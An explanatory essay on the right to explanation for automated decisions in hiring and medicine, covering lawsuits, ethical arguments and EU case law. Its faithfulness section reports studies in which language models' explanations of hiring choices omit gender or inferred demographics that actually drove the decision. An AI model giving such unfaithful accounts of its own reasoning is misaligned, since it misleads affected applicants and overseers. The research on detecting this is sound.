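# The right to explanation for automated decisions in medicine and hiring, and whether models' explanations can be trusted

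## What counts as an explanation of an automated decision

The right to explanation is a person's legal or moral claim to be told why an automated or AI-assisted decision about them came out as it did. It arises in hiring, where employers use software to sort and rank applications, and in medicine, where hospitals use it to read scans and insurers use it to decide whether to cover treatment. Many of these systems are neural networks, which learn from past examples rather than follow rules written by a programmer. Nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from such a model, so an explanation usually comes from a separate step afterwards and may misdescribe what drove the output. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers also use the word "explanation" for different things, so people who agree that the right exists can still disagree about what an explanation must include.

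The affected person is the applicant, patient or policyholder the decision is about. The deployer is the employer, hospital or insurer that uses the system to make the decision. The developer is the company that built the system, often separate from the deployer.

### An applicant and a patient

Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday for discrimination by age, race and disability, after sending more than 100 applications to employers that use its recruitment platform. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m., according to court documents described by the Californian broadcaster KEYT. An email in the small hours made him think "this is not a human", he said in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The court accepted that such a quick reply might be evidence of automation. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024),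 a commentary in the Employee Relations Law Journal, suggests a simpler possibility, that the employer set "knockout" criteria, such as a minimum qualification, and a computer applied them automatically.

Those two readings call for very different explanations, because a knockout rule can be stated in one sentence, while a ranking that a model has learned from past data is harder to summarize. Mobley would presumably want to know which kind of system rejected him, what in his application counted against him, and whether his age, race or disability played any part. It is less clear whom he should ask, since Workday says that employers make the hiring decisions, but an employer may know little about how the software produced its output. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Rejecting Your CV Because of Your Age or Race?* reported that, as of July 2026, a federal judge had let key claims proceed without any finding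 that Workday discriminated.

Some applicants may not know that there is an automated decision to ask about. The Independent's *Job hunters sue AI hiring firm for ranking them without their knowledge* describes a lawsuit in which two job hunters allege that the hiring platform Eightfold gives each applicant a "match score" from 0 to 5, that employers discard low scorers before a person looks at them, and that applicants have no way to dispute the score.

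When an algorithm flags a patient's CT scan and the radiologist thinks the flag is a mistake, the patient can ask the radiologist why. McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 outpatients waiting for a CT or MRI scan at an Alabama hospital. About 90% agreed that they should know if AI had been applied to their images, and 201 of 222 wanted a doctor who disagreed with the AI to explain the disagreement in the report. Two-thirds said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the survey covered one hospital, did not record how many people declined to take part, and offered hardly any alternative to "explain the disagreement" except a summary that left the AI out. The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*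 summarises an earlier Dutch study that interviewed 20 radiology patients. They wanted proof that the technology works, and they wanted to know how the hospital uses it and who is responsible for its errors.

Radiologists are more divided. *From resistance to reliance* interviewed 18, of whom ten said that patients should be informed and able to consent. Five saw no need for disclosure as long as a radiologist reviews the result, and compared AI to the image-processing steps that patients never hear about.

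### Notice, description, reasons, justification

What these people want falls under four headings. The answers in the table are invented.

| | To the applicant | To the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "We use software to screen applications." | "Software read your scan as well as the radiologist." |
| General description | "It compares each CV with the job description and gives a score. Recruiters look at the top fifty." | "It learned from past scans to mark spots that may be tumours. Some of the spots it marks are harmless." |
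| Reasons for the decision | "You scored below the cut-off mainly because your CV shows no project management since 2021." | "It marked a spot in your left lung because of the irregular edge." |
| Justification | "The job is managing projects, and recent practice predicts who does it well." | "Clinical guidelines recommend a second scan for a spot of that size." |

From notice alone, an affected person learns only that a system had a part in the decision. This does not help them challenge the outcome, but without notice they have nothing to prompt them to ask for more information. The complaint against Eightfold is about this lack of notice.

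A general description of the system is the same for everyone, so a deployer can write it before anyone applies. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) distinguishes explanations by timing. Information given before a decision (ex ante) covers the system and its possible consequences, while information given afterwards (ex post) must let the person contest the result. This distinction has contributed to a long dispute over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) sets out a strict reading, under which the regulation guarantees only a "right to be informed" about the system's functionality, not an explanation of the decision reached. Newer laws can require both, as the EU's AI Act does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026)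 quotes the Act's wording, which covers the role of the system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

Reasons and justification are the two concepts people most often confuse. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how philosophers and psychologists understand explanation, separates them: a justification says why a decision is good, and need not describe how anyone reached it. Not all legal writers accept this distinction. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, so that a justification must give the causes of a decision and also argue that it was right and just. If an employer defends a rejection with a good argument that played no role in it, the employer has justified the rejection without explaining it by Miller's definition, but has not justified it by the second.

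*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which examines credit scoring, argues that technical explanation methods show how a model arrived at a score but not why the lender was entitled to use it. The article notes that European regulators, in their guidelines, also ask why the deployer considers the data pertinent. An accurate statement that a postcode lowered someone's score does not answer that question, and neither can inspecting the model, because the question concerns the deployer's choice of what to measure.

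People who can ask whatever they like ask about all of this. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people with little knowledge of AI half an hour to question a researcher about one of two systems before voting on whether to adopt it. One was a wristband that detects falls among older people. The other was the AMS algorithm, which Austria's public employment agency commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work but never put into live use. Participants asked 28 questions about which personal features the employment tool considers and how it weighs them, and many wanted to know what the agency intended by it. One job-seeker asked for their own results and then, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Only six questions across both systems concerned how a system would handle a particular case, probably because participants were voting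 on a policy and none had just lost out from a decision. The answers made nine participants more confident in their vote, but only four reported understanding the system better afterwards, and six reported understanding it less.

### Who is asking

Different readers need different explanations of the same decision. People affected by it want to know whether to contest it or what to change before trying again. The clinicians or recruiters who use the system have to judge at the time whether to follow it, and then answer for the decision. Under the AMS design, a counsellor could overrule the score's grouping but had to give a reason. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) identifies medicine and law as fields where justifying decisions is part of the job, whatever technology is used. If an AI output influenced the decision, how the AI reached it may belong in that justification.

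A regulator or court needs different information because it has to establish whether a deployer broke a rule. An explanation of a single rejection cannot show whether the system rejects older applicants more often than younger ones with the same record. The regulator or court also needs documents because, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the decider never recorded.

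*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where those giving and receiving an explanation both want it to be informative, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it are in a cooperative setting, but a bank that has refused a loan does not want its explanation to help the customer complain. An employer that has rejected an applicant is in the bank's position, as is an insurer that has refused to pay for a treatment, so medicine includes both kinds of setting.

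### How a model turns a person into a score

A hiring model receives each applicant as a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers, such as years of experience and a 1 or a 0 for whether there is a gap in employment. A medical imaging model receives a scan as a list of pixel brightnesses. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs closely match the known outcomes of many past cases. The trained model is a function that takes in a list and returns a score, and the deployer then applies a cut-off or a ranking to the scores.

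In a simple model the weights mean something. The AMS algorithm was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability. Take an invented hiring version with two inputs:

z = −2 + 0.4 × (years of experience) − 0.8 × (1 if there is an employment gap, otherwise 0)

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant with five years' experience and a gap gets z = −0.8 and a probability of 31%. Without the gap, z is 0 and the probability 50%. Anyone can see what the gap cost, and it takes 0.8 off z for every applicant alike. (Whether it should cost anything is a matter of justification. An employment gap can be a proxy for disability, an input that stands in for a protected trait.)

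A neural network is built from many small units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative result with zero, and passes the result on. Suppose that one unit computes gap + short last job − 1, where each input is 1 if the applicant has that mark and 0 if not, and replaces negative results with zero. The network then subtracts 0.8 times the unit's result from the applicant's score. An applicant with both marks loses 0.8, while an applicant with only the gap loses nothing. The weight on the gap is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to work out how the gap affected either score. For the applicant with both marks, removing either one restores the whole 0.8, and nothing in the arithmetic determines how to divide the loss between them. Real networks contain millions or billions of such weights. Bordt and colleagues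 conclude that for a complicated function there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each input contributed, so even an expert with full access could not find a single true reason.

Even for a simple model, an explanation can only mention the model's inputs. If smoking causes a disease, and the data include age and blood pressure but not smoking history, an explanation of the diagnosis may name age instead.

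### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

Engineers can respond in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its own structure serves as the explanation, like the two-input formula above. How simple it must be depends on the reader, but most readers could not follow a formula with three hundred terms. Or they can use whatever model performs best and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output, produced afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. This may be a number for each input's share in the score, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, or, with a language model, a paragraph of prose. Post-hoc methods appeal to deployers because they do not limit the model's complexity or require deployers to disclose the model.

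An interpretable model's mechanism serves as its explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the mechanism and can be wrong about it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the field its standard terms for this problem. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that a model may reach the right conclusion by a different route from the sound one its explanation describes. A radiologist who reads that a network flagged a spot for its irregular edge can see that the edge is irregular, but may still not know whether that is why the network flagged it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) illustrates the danger with a doctor who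 accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it, which leads to the wrong treatment.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a small hiring experiment by Matton and colleagues, which shows that a model's explanations can omit a factor that influenced its decision. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. The model chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and one of its explanations said that only she had problem-solving skills. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and an explanation cited her age and experience. Swapping the genders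 had raised the 54-year-old's selection rate from 26% to 70%, but the explanations never named gender as a factor. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence.

A newer paper, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), reports the same kind of omission under more realistic conditions. Models inferred applicants' demographics from cues such as the college they attended, and their written reasoning did not show the resulting bias. Such explanations still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, models' explanations of their own answers help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. But for the most advanced models, about 7% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor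 who relied on them got the answer wrong. Explanations vary in how faithful they are, and a reader cannot tell how faithful one is just by reading it. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, checking this requires a test that the explanation could fail, and the gender swap is an example of such a test.

Suppose a hospital had used that model to fill the post and written to the 54-year-old man that the other candidate showed problem-solving skills. The letter would give him a reason in plain words. But taking a course in problem solving and applying again might not help him much, since a man with exactly those skills also lost in the swapped version. He also wouldn't learn that he might have a claim for sex discrimination. Bordt and colleagues argue that people need a true explanation to contest a decision or do better next time, and that a deployer who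 expects a challenge has no incentive to provide one. The hospital would have formally met its duty to explain with a false account of how the model decided, and neither the man nor a court could tell unless somebody tested it.

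## Why people may be owed an explanation

Whether the hospital in that example owed the rejected nurse an explanation is a separate question from whether the one it gave was true. Philosophers have given several reasons for a duty to explain. Some of these reasons require an accurate account of what drove the model's output, while others require much less.

### Using the rules and correcting mistakes

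Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) rests the duty on what she calls informed self-advocacy. This covers three abilities: having a say in what the rules are, adapting one's behaviour to them to reach one's goals, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, arrested on a charge that nobody will tell him, can do none of these. The argument runs:

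1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over their prospects and they cannot realistically avoid it.
2. Secret or unintelligible rules, including those inside algorithms, threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a tolerable cost, meaning one that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept.
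5. So people have a right to explanation against those decision-makers.

An objector to premise 3 might say that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to supply than an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency, even though no employer had explained its decision. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh replies that most people with the same evidence would not have known what to make of it. An applicant who learns that she was rejected because of her credit score may not realise that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She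 needs the employer's reason for using the score to recognise either.

Premise 4 limits what the right includes. A personal account of every decision would cost too much, so Vredenburgh asks for the main rules, the reasons in their favour and general facts about what tends to produce the results those rules reward. She also asks for free expert advisers to help people use this information. In her Australian example, the government used an algorithm that assumed welfare claimants earned their income evenly over the year, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning how the system had handled their own case.

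Vredenburgh considers false explanations useless or harmful, but she allows approximations, such as explaining a neural network through a simpler model whose outputs largely match. This is risky because an approximation can omit a rule that decides someone's case. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) imagine a system for predicting reoffending that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely high risk. The name is so rare that a good summary of the system's general rules would leave it out, so a person named Aloysius would not learn why he was rated high risk. They also cite a real CV-screening tool that learned to favour applicants named Jared. A summary may be enough for someone deciding which qualification to take next, but someone who suspects a mistake in their own case may need a faithful explanation of that case.

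Vredenburgh argues that people are owed the most explanation when a decision harms them or denies them something they are entitled to, and less when they are competing for a benefit. She considers one employer's decision lower-stakes than a credit decision, and in a footnote she leaves open how far the duty to explain extends across the labour market. Grant and colleagues doubt that employers have this duty at all. But it seems wrong to judge the stakes one employer at a time when many use the same software. Vredenburgh notes that personal explanations matter less where banks have to use several different scoring models. By the same reasoning, they matter more to Derek Mobley, whose many applications all went through one company's platform. In medicine, the argument applies better to an insurer's refusal to pay than to a diagnosis, because a policyholder can correct an error in the claim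 or supply a missing document, while a patient has no similar way to change a scan.

### Respect, and the comparison with human reasons

Another argument would apply even to someone who could do nothing with an explanation. Respecting people means treating them as agents who act for reasons and can weigh them, rather than only as objects whose behaviour one predicts. A deployer that makes an important decision about a person without giving reasons treats that person only as an object to predict, so it owes them reasons. Grant and colleagues attribute this idea to Selbst and Barocas, who count respect for "personhood" among the goals of explanations. In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham also discuss what information about algorithmic systems people owe one another.

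Respect requires a truthful explanation, not merely a useful one, because a deployer that passes off a convincing story as its reasons manipulates the person it claims to respect. But a truthful explanation need not describe how the model works. An employer could admit that it ranks applicants with software it cannot explain, say why it considers the ranking fair, and name the person who answers for the result. Some applicants would find that respectful and others insulting, and the argument does not settle who is right. It also seems to fit hiring better than medicine. An applicant can complain that the employer judged her character from other people's records, but a tumour is an object, and the patient presumably wants the hospital to treat it as one.

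People may explain their decisions no better than algorithms do. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) ask whether those who require transparency of algorithms apply a double standard, since nobody requires as much of a person. In support of this objection, Grant and colleagues cite psychological research going back to the 1970s that casts doubt on whether people have reliable access to their own decision-making. People who do know their reasons may not report them honestly. A recruiter who says that a candidate "lacked focus" may also be giving a plausible post-hoc explanation that doesn't reflect how the decision was made.

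Grant and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that it counts against human judgment as well as opaque models, and so does not make opaque models acceptable. Deployers often have a third option, an interpretable model, which in many fields predicts better than human experts and about as well as a neural network. Institutions also do not excuse people from giving reasons. Vredenburgh points out that British law requires employers to give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks.

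Researchers could also swap the two nurses' genders and run the model again, which they can't do with a recruiter who has already met both candidates. It may be reasonable to expect more of software where more is possible. But the double-standard objection does hold against demands for a complete account of what caused a decision, because no person could give one.

### Contesting a diagnosis

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, begin with a narrower matter, what a patient would have to know to challenge a diagnosis that involved AI. They argue that European data protection law should also be read this way, as requiring enough explanation for a person to contest the decision. Their ethical argument has these steps:

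1. Patients have a right to privacy and a right to protect themselves against harm and discrimination.
2. An AI system can threaten these through the data it uses, its biases, its errors, and the way a hospital divides work between software and staff.
3. Patients cannot protect themselves unless they can contest a diagnosis effectively, and a bare right to say "I disagree" does not achieve that.
4. To contest effectively, they need information about all four matters.
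5. So they have a right to that information.

The paper lists thirteen items, from the sources of the patient's data to who bears legal responsibility. The hospital must always tell the patient that it used AI advice, but it has to supply the rest only if the patient contests the result. Clinicians have a similar duty, but what they must explain differs because questions about training data, for example, don't apply to them.

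Little of the list concerns how the model works. A hospital with good records could answer questions about bias tests, error rates and the division of labour without any explanation method. Only two items seem to need a faithful explanation of the individual output, namely the key data behind the diagnosis and the changes that would lead the hospital to reconsider it. For the rest, the patient needs accurate information about how people built, tested and used the system.

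In a later article, *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm conclude that the output of an explanation method will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a decision. For example, a patient might have expected a different diagnosis because a neighbour with the same symptoms received it. She wants to know why the doctor ruled it out, but a list of the features that the system associates with her own disease does not tell her. The method also simplifies the model, and the doctor will probably simplify the explanation again when passing it on to her.

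One of the article's own examples supports the opposite conclusion. A patient hears that a certain feature matters for the diagnosis, but knows she never had the test that would supply it. She may have found a real mistake if the explanation is faithful, but otherwise she will pursue an imaginary one. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the article relies on questions patients would be likely to ask, not on a record of what they asked.

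Ploug and Holm suggest that the demands may be stronger where interests conflict, as in lending. The interests of employers and applicants can also conflict, so an applicant could reasonably claim everything on the list that applies to hiring, along with figures on how other applicants fared. Applicants and patients gain little from any of this unless they have someone to appeal to. Vredenburgh observes that a person refused state benefits cannot use an explanation to overturn the refusal if there is no appeals process.

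### A patient's own choice

Medicine has a further argument, from autonomy, which also underlies the rules on consent:

1. A patient has the right to decide about treatment with an adequate understanding of the grounds for it.
2. Where an AI output is among those grounds, an adequate understanding includes how the system reached it.
3. So the patient has a right to an explanation of the output.

Gerdes (2025) defends the second premise and warns of a "double paternalism" in which the physician follows a recommendation she cannot understand and the patient then follows the physician.

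*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) disputes the view that nobody should trust a system on accuracy alone, and that the system, or the expert using it, must show how a recommendation follows from causal knowledge of the field. As Grant and colleagues summarise London's argument, doctors often cannot do this for their existing diagnostic methods, because nobody understands the mechanisms well, and they do not wrong their patients by failing to explain what they do not know. Medicine also accepts treatments whose mechanisms are poorly understood if trials have shown that they work. The Dutch radiology patients asked for the same kind of proof.

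London's comparison is incomplete. A doctor who cannot explain how a drug acts on the body can usually say why she is prescribing it to this patient, but if she relies on an opaque diagnostic model, she may be unable to explain even that.

Another reply is that a doctor who knows something about a patient that a model may have missed cannot tell how far to correct the model's output without knowing what influenced it. Grant and colleagues imagine a judge with the same difficulty. The judge's software rates a defendant as dangerous because of his long criminal record, although a neurologist has testified that a brain tumour, since removed, caused the crimes. The software takes no account of the testimony because its designers did not provide for such evidence. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* also argues from the needs of decision-makers, and presents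 this as a case that sceptics can accept on their own terms.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that favouring interpretability over accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". It points out that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. Designers should take that preference into account, but a patient might fairly ask why it should count for more than a better diagnosis.

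A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* accepts explanations that are practical rather than exhaustive, combined with validation in real clinical settings. Such an explanation only needs to help a doctor and patient decide together, but it must be roughly faithful to how the system reached its output, or both may trust a mistake.

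London's comparison helps employers much less. A hospital can check many diagnoses against a biopsy or the later course of the illness, but an employer does not usually find out how well rejected applicants would have done. Accuracy would not be enough anyway. Grant and colleagues describe an employer who avoids hiring from a racial group because its members are less qualified on average, as a result of structural discrimination. The employer has a duty to ignore that average even if it is correct.

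### The decision and the system

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the need for an explanation comes from the particular decision, not from the system that contributes to it. Suppose software moves a scan to the top of a radiologist's pile, and a surgeon later removes part of the patient's lung. On Robbins' view, the operation calls for an explanation, which the surgeon can give by citing the biopsy, but the reordering probably does not. Robbins adds that checking a system's reasons requires a list of acceptable considerations, and that having such a list would rule out machine learning, presumably because anyone who had it could write the rules directly.

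This second point looks weaker than the first, because people can recognise a bad reason without a full list of good ones. Nobody needed a complete theory of hiring, for example, to see the problem with Amazon's recruitment model, which the company abandoned after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) respond to the first point in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that a human cannot properly be responsible for a decision based on a system's recommendation without an explanation of that recommendation. If the surgeon operated mainly because of a model's output, citing the biopsy would leave out her main reason.

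Employers often cannot separate the decision from the system in this way. If they discard low-scoring applications unread, as the Eightfold plaintiffs allege, the score determines the outcome and no recruiter can give independent reasons for it. Robbins' distinction would therefore exempt much medical software, but very little automated screening, from having to be explained.

### Duties beyond explanation

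A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him how she did it. Grant and colleagues use this example to argue that decision-makers owe people "due consideration", a procedure that responds properly to their moral claims, whether or not anyone discloses how it works. A deployer must use accurate methods to establish the facts about a person, take account of readily available evidence in the person's favour, and ignore evidence it has no right to use. It must also follow acceptable rules when deciding how to act on those facts. For example, an employer that has promised someone a post must give weight to the promise. Opaque models make it hard to know whether a deployer has done any of this. If an employer deletes an applicant's gender from a CV, a model can still infer it from the rest of the document, possibly without anyone noticing.

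Grant and colleagues argue that some decisions must also be made by a person. They imagine a court that replaces each juror with a model that reaches the same verdict by the same rules. The verdict is just as accurate and the defendant gets just as much information, but no fellow citizen has weighed his case and taken responsibility for the result. Adding a human who approves the software's recommendation without thought would not help. Readers who think only the verdict matters will not share this intuition, and those who do may still wonder how widely it applies. Grant and colleagues apply it to choosing treatment for an unconscious partner, but a first sift of 500 job applications seems a less obvious case.

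These duties can require more faithful explanations than the right to explanation does, but less disclosure. A plausible explanation might satisfy an applicant, but an employer that needs to know whether its model infers gender has to find out what the model does. If it cannot, Grant and colleagues hold that it has a strong but not decisive reason to use an interpretable model instead. The strength of that reason depends on how much less accurate the simpler model would be. The difference may be small for sorting CVs. For mammograms, Grant and colleagues themselves cite opaque systems that outperform radiologists, and a patient could reasonably prefer a more accurate system to one her hospital understands.

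## The right to explanation in European law

Two European Union laws give people a right to an explanation of decisions that software has made, or helped to make, about them. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 adds a right for some decisions that people make with the help of AI, although it will probably have no practical effect before 2 December 2027. A rejected job applicant will often be able to use one of these laws, but a patient whose doctor read a scan with the help of software usually cannot use either.

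### What the GDPR requires

The duties in the GDPR fall on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use someone's personal data. In hiring and medicine this is usually the deployer. The controller must give the person certain information without being asked, under Article 13 when it collects the data directly from them, for example through an application form, and under Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for information at any time, and the controller normally has a month to reply.

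If a controller makes automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 covers, all three articles require it to tell the person so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the decisions' significance and likely consequences for them.

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

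The conditions are stricter for certain sensitive data, including health data. A controller may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital could therefore rarely leave a treatment decision to software without the patient's consent.

None of these articles contains the word "explanation". The word appears in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation but create no rights on their own. The recital gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a solely automated decision and lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have.

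### The dispute over the text

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2017) told machine-learning researchers that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that people could tell which inputs mattered most.

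In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed that the regulation gives people a right to have individual decisions explained. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the non-binding recital. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller collects data, before there is any decision to explain, so they argued that the "logic involved" could only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they gave it the same meaning. On this reading, an employer could write one description of its software and send it to everyone who asked.

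Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that one can separate the logic of a system from the decision it reaches. With a simple model such as the two-input hiring formula described earlier, anyone who knows the formula and their own data can work out their score. (With a neural network they could repeat the arithmetic and still not know why the score was low.)

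The drafting history favours Wachter and colleagues' reading. But under that reading, people have a right to contest decisions without the information they would need to do so, and the courts eventually gave that problem more weight than the drafting history.

### When a score is itself a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has rejected the argument that a company that only supplies scores makes no decisions and so has nothing to explain. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* summarises the facts. A consumer failed to get credit because of his SCHUFA score, then asked the agency to explain the logic behind it and erase his data. SCHUFA told him his score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and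 said that its customers made the decisions.

If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the consumer could not get a useful explanation from anyone. The lender would have to explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a passage that calls this a "lacuna in legal protection". The CJEU therefore held in *Case C-634/21* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the finding that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so controllers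 must comply with it even if nobody objects.

Job applicants can face the same gap, as Derek Mobley's dispute with Workday suggests. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but a recruitment platform often processes applications on the employer's instructions. In that case, the employer would remain the controller and owe the explanation. Under the ruling, the employer still could not avoid Article 22 simply by having a recruiter confirm each rejection.

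The Court did not say how often a deployer must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. An employer that discards every application below a cut-off, as the plaintiffs in the Eightfold case allege, clearly does so. A recruiter who reads all the applications and regularly interviews low scorers probably does not, and neither does a radiologist who examines the scan herself and uses software as a second reader. Whether a deployer meets the test therefore depends largely on whether people actually depart from the system's advice, which researchers can test by experiment.

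### The phone contract case

SCHUFA left open what the "meaningful information" must contain, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out. The CJEU answered much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, named only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

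The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score. A federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK had to sue again.

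The Vienna court that heard her second case saw clear signs that the company's information was untrue. The score it had disclosed to CK showed very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose at least:

- the data about CK that it had processed for each factor
- the formula
- the value she received for each factor
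- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required the company to disclose this much.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached about them. This settled the main point of the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court cited Recital 71, but it also reasoned from purpose, as they had, arguing that people cannot effectively exercise their right to contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it.

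### What the controller must disclose

The judgment requires the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way that lets the person understand which data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must also understand how the controller used the data. The corresponding paragraph of the English judgment does not contain those words, and the press release does not bind the Court. But a controller could hardly explain its procedure and principles without explaining how it used the data.

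The formula that the expert wanted would not be enough, because according to the CJEU, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The controller also cannot use its system's complexity as a reason not to explain. An employer that uses a neural network would therefore need to give applicants a simpler account of what the model did, rather than send them a file of weights or tell them that the model is too complicated to explain.

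The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a controller can obtain by changing the inputs and running the model again. Suppose an employer uses the two-input hiring formula with a cut-off of 45%. The applicant with five years' experience and an employment gap scored 31%. She would have passed without the gap, or with the gap and six and a half years' experience.

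The employer could truthfully mention only the experience, but this would hide the effect of the gap, which may be a proxy for disability. The judgment does not settle which variations a controller has to mention. A controller that chose variations to avoid a discrimination claim would arguably defeat the purpose of the right, since the Court wants the explanation to help people contest the decision.

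The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. The hospital's letter to the rejected nurse, discussed earlier, would fail this test because it left out the effect of gender. But the nurse would still have to discover that the letter was false. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU's answer contains no such requirement, and it did not endorse the expert's list of other people's scores. The court did require Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the result it had given CK differed from the real one. CK could tell that something was wrong because the explanation plainly contradicted what had happened, but few people receive such an obvious sign.

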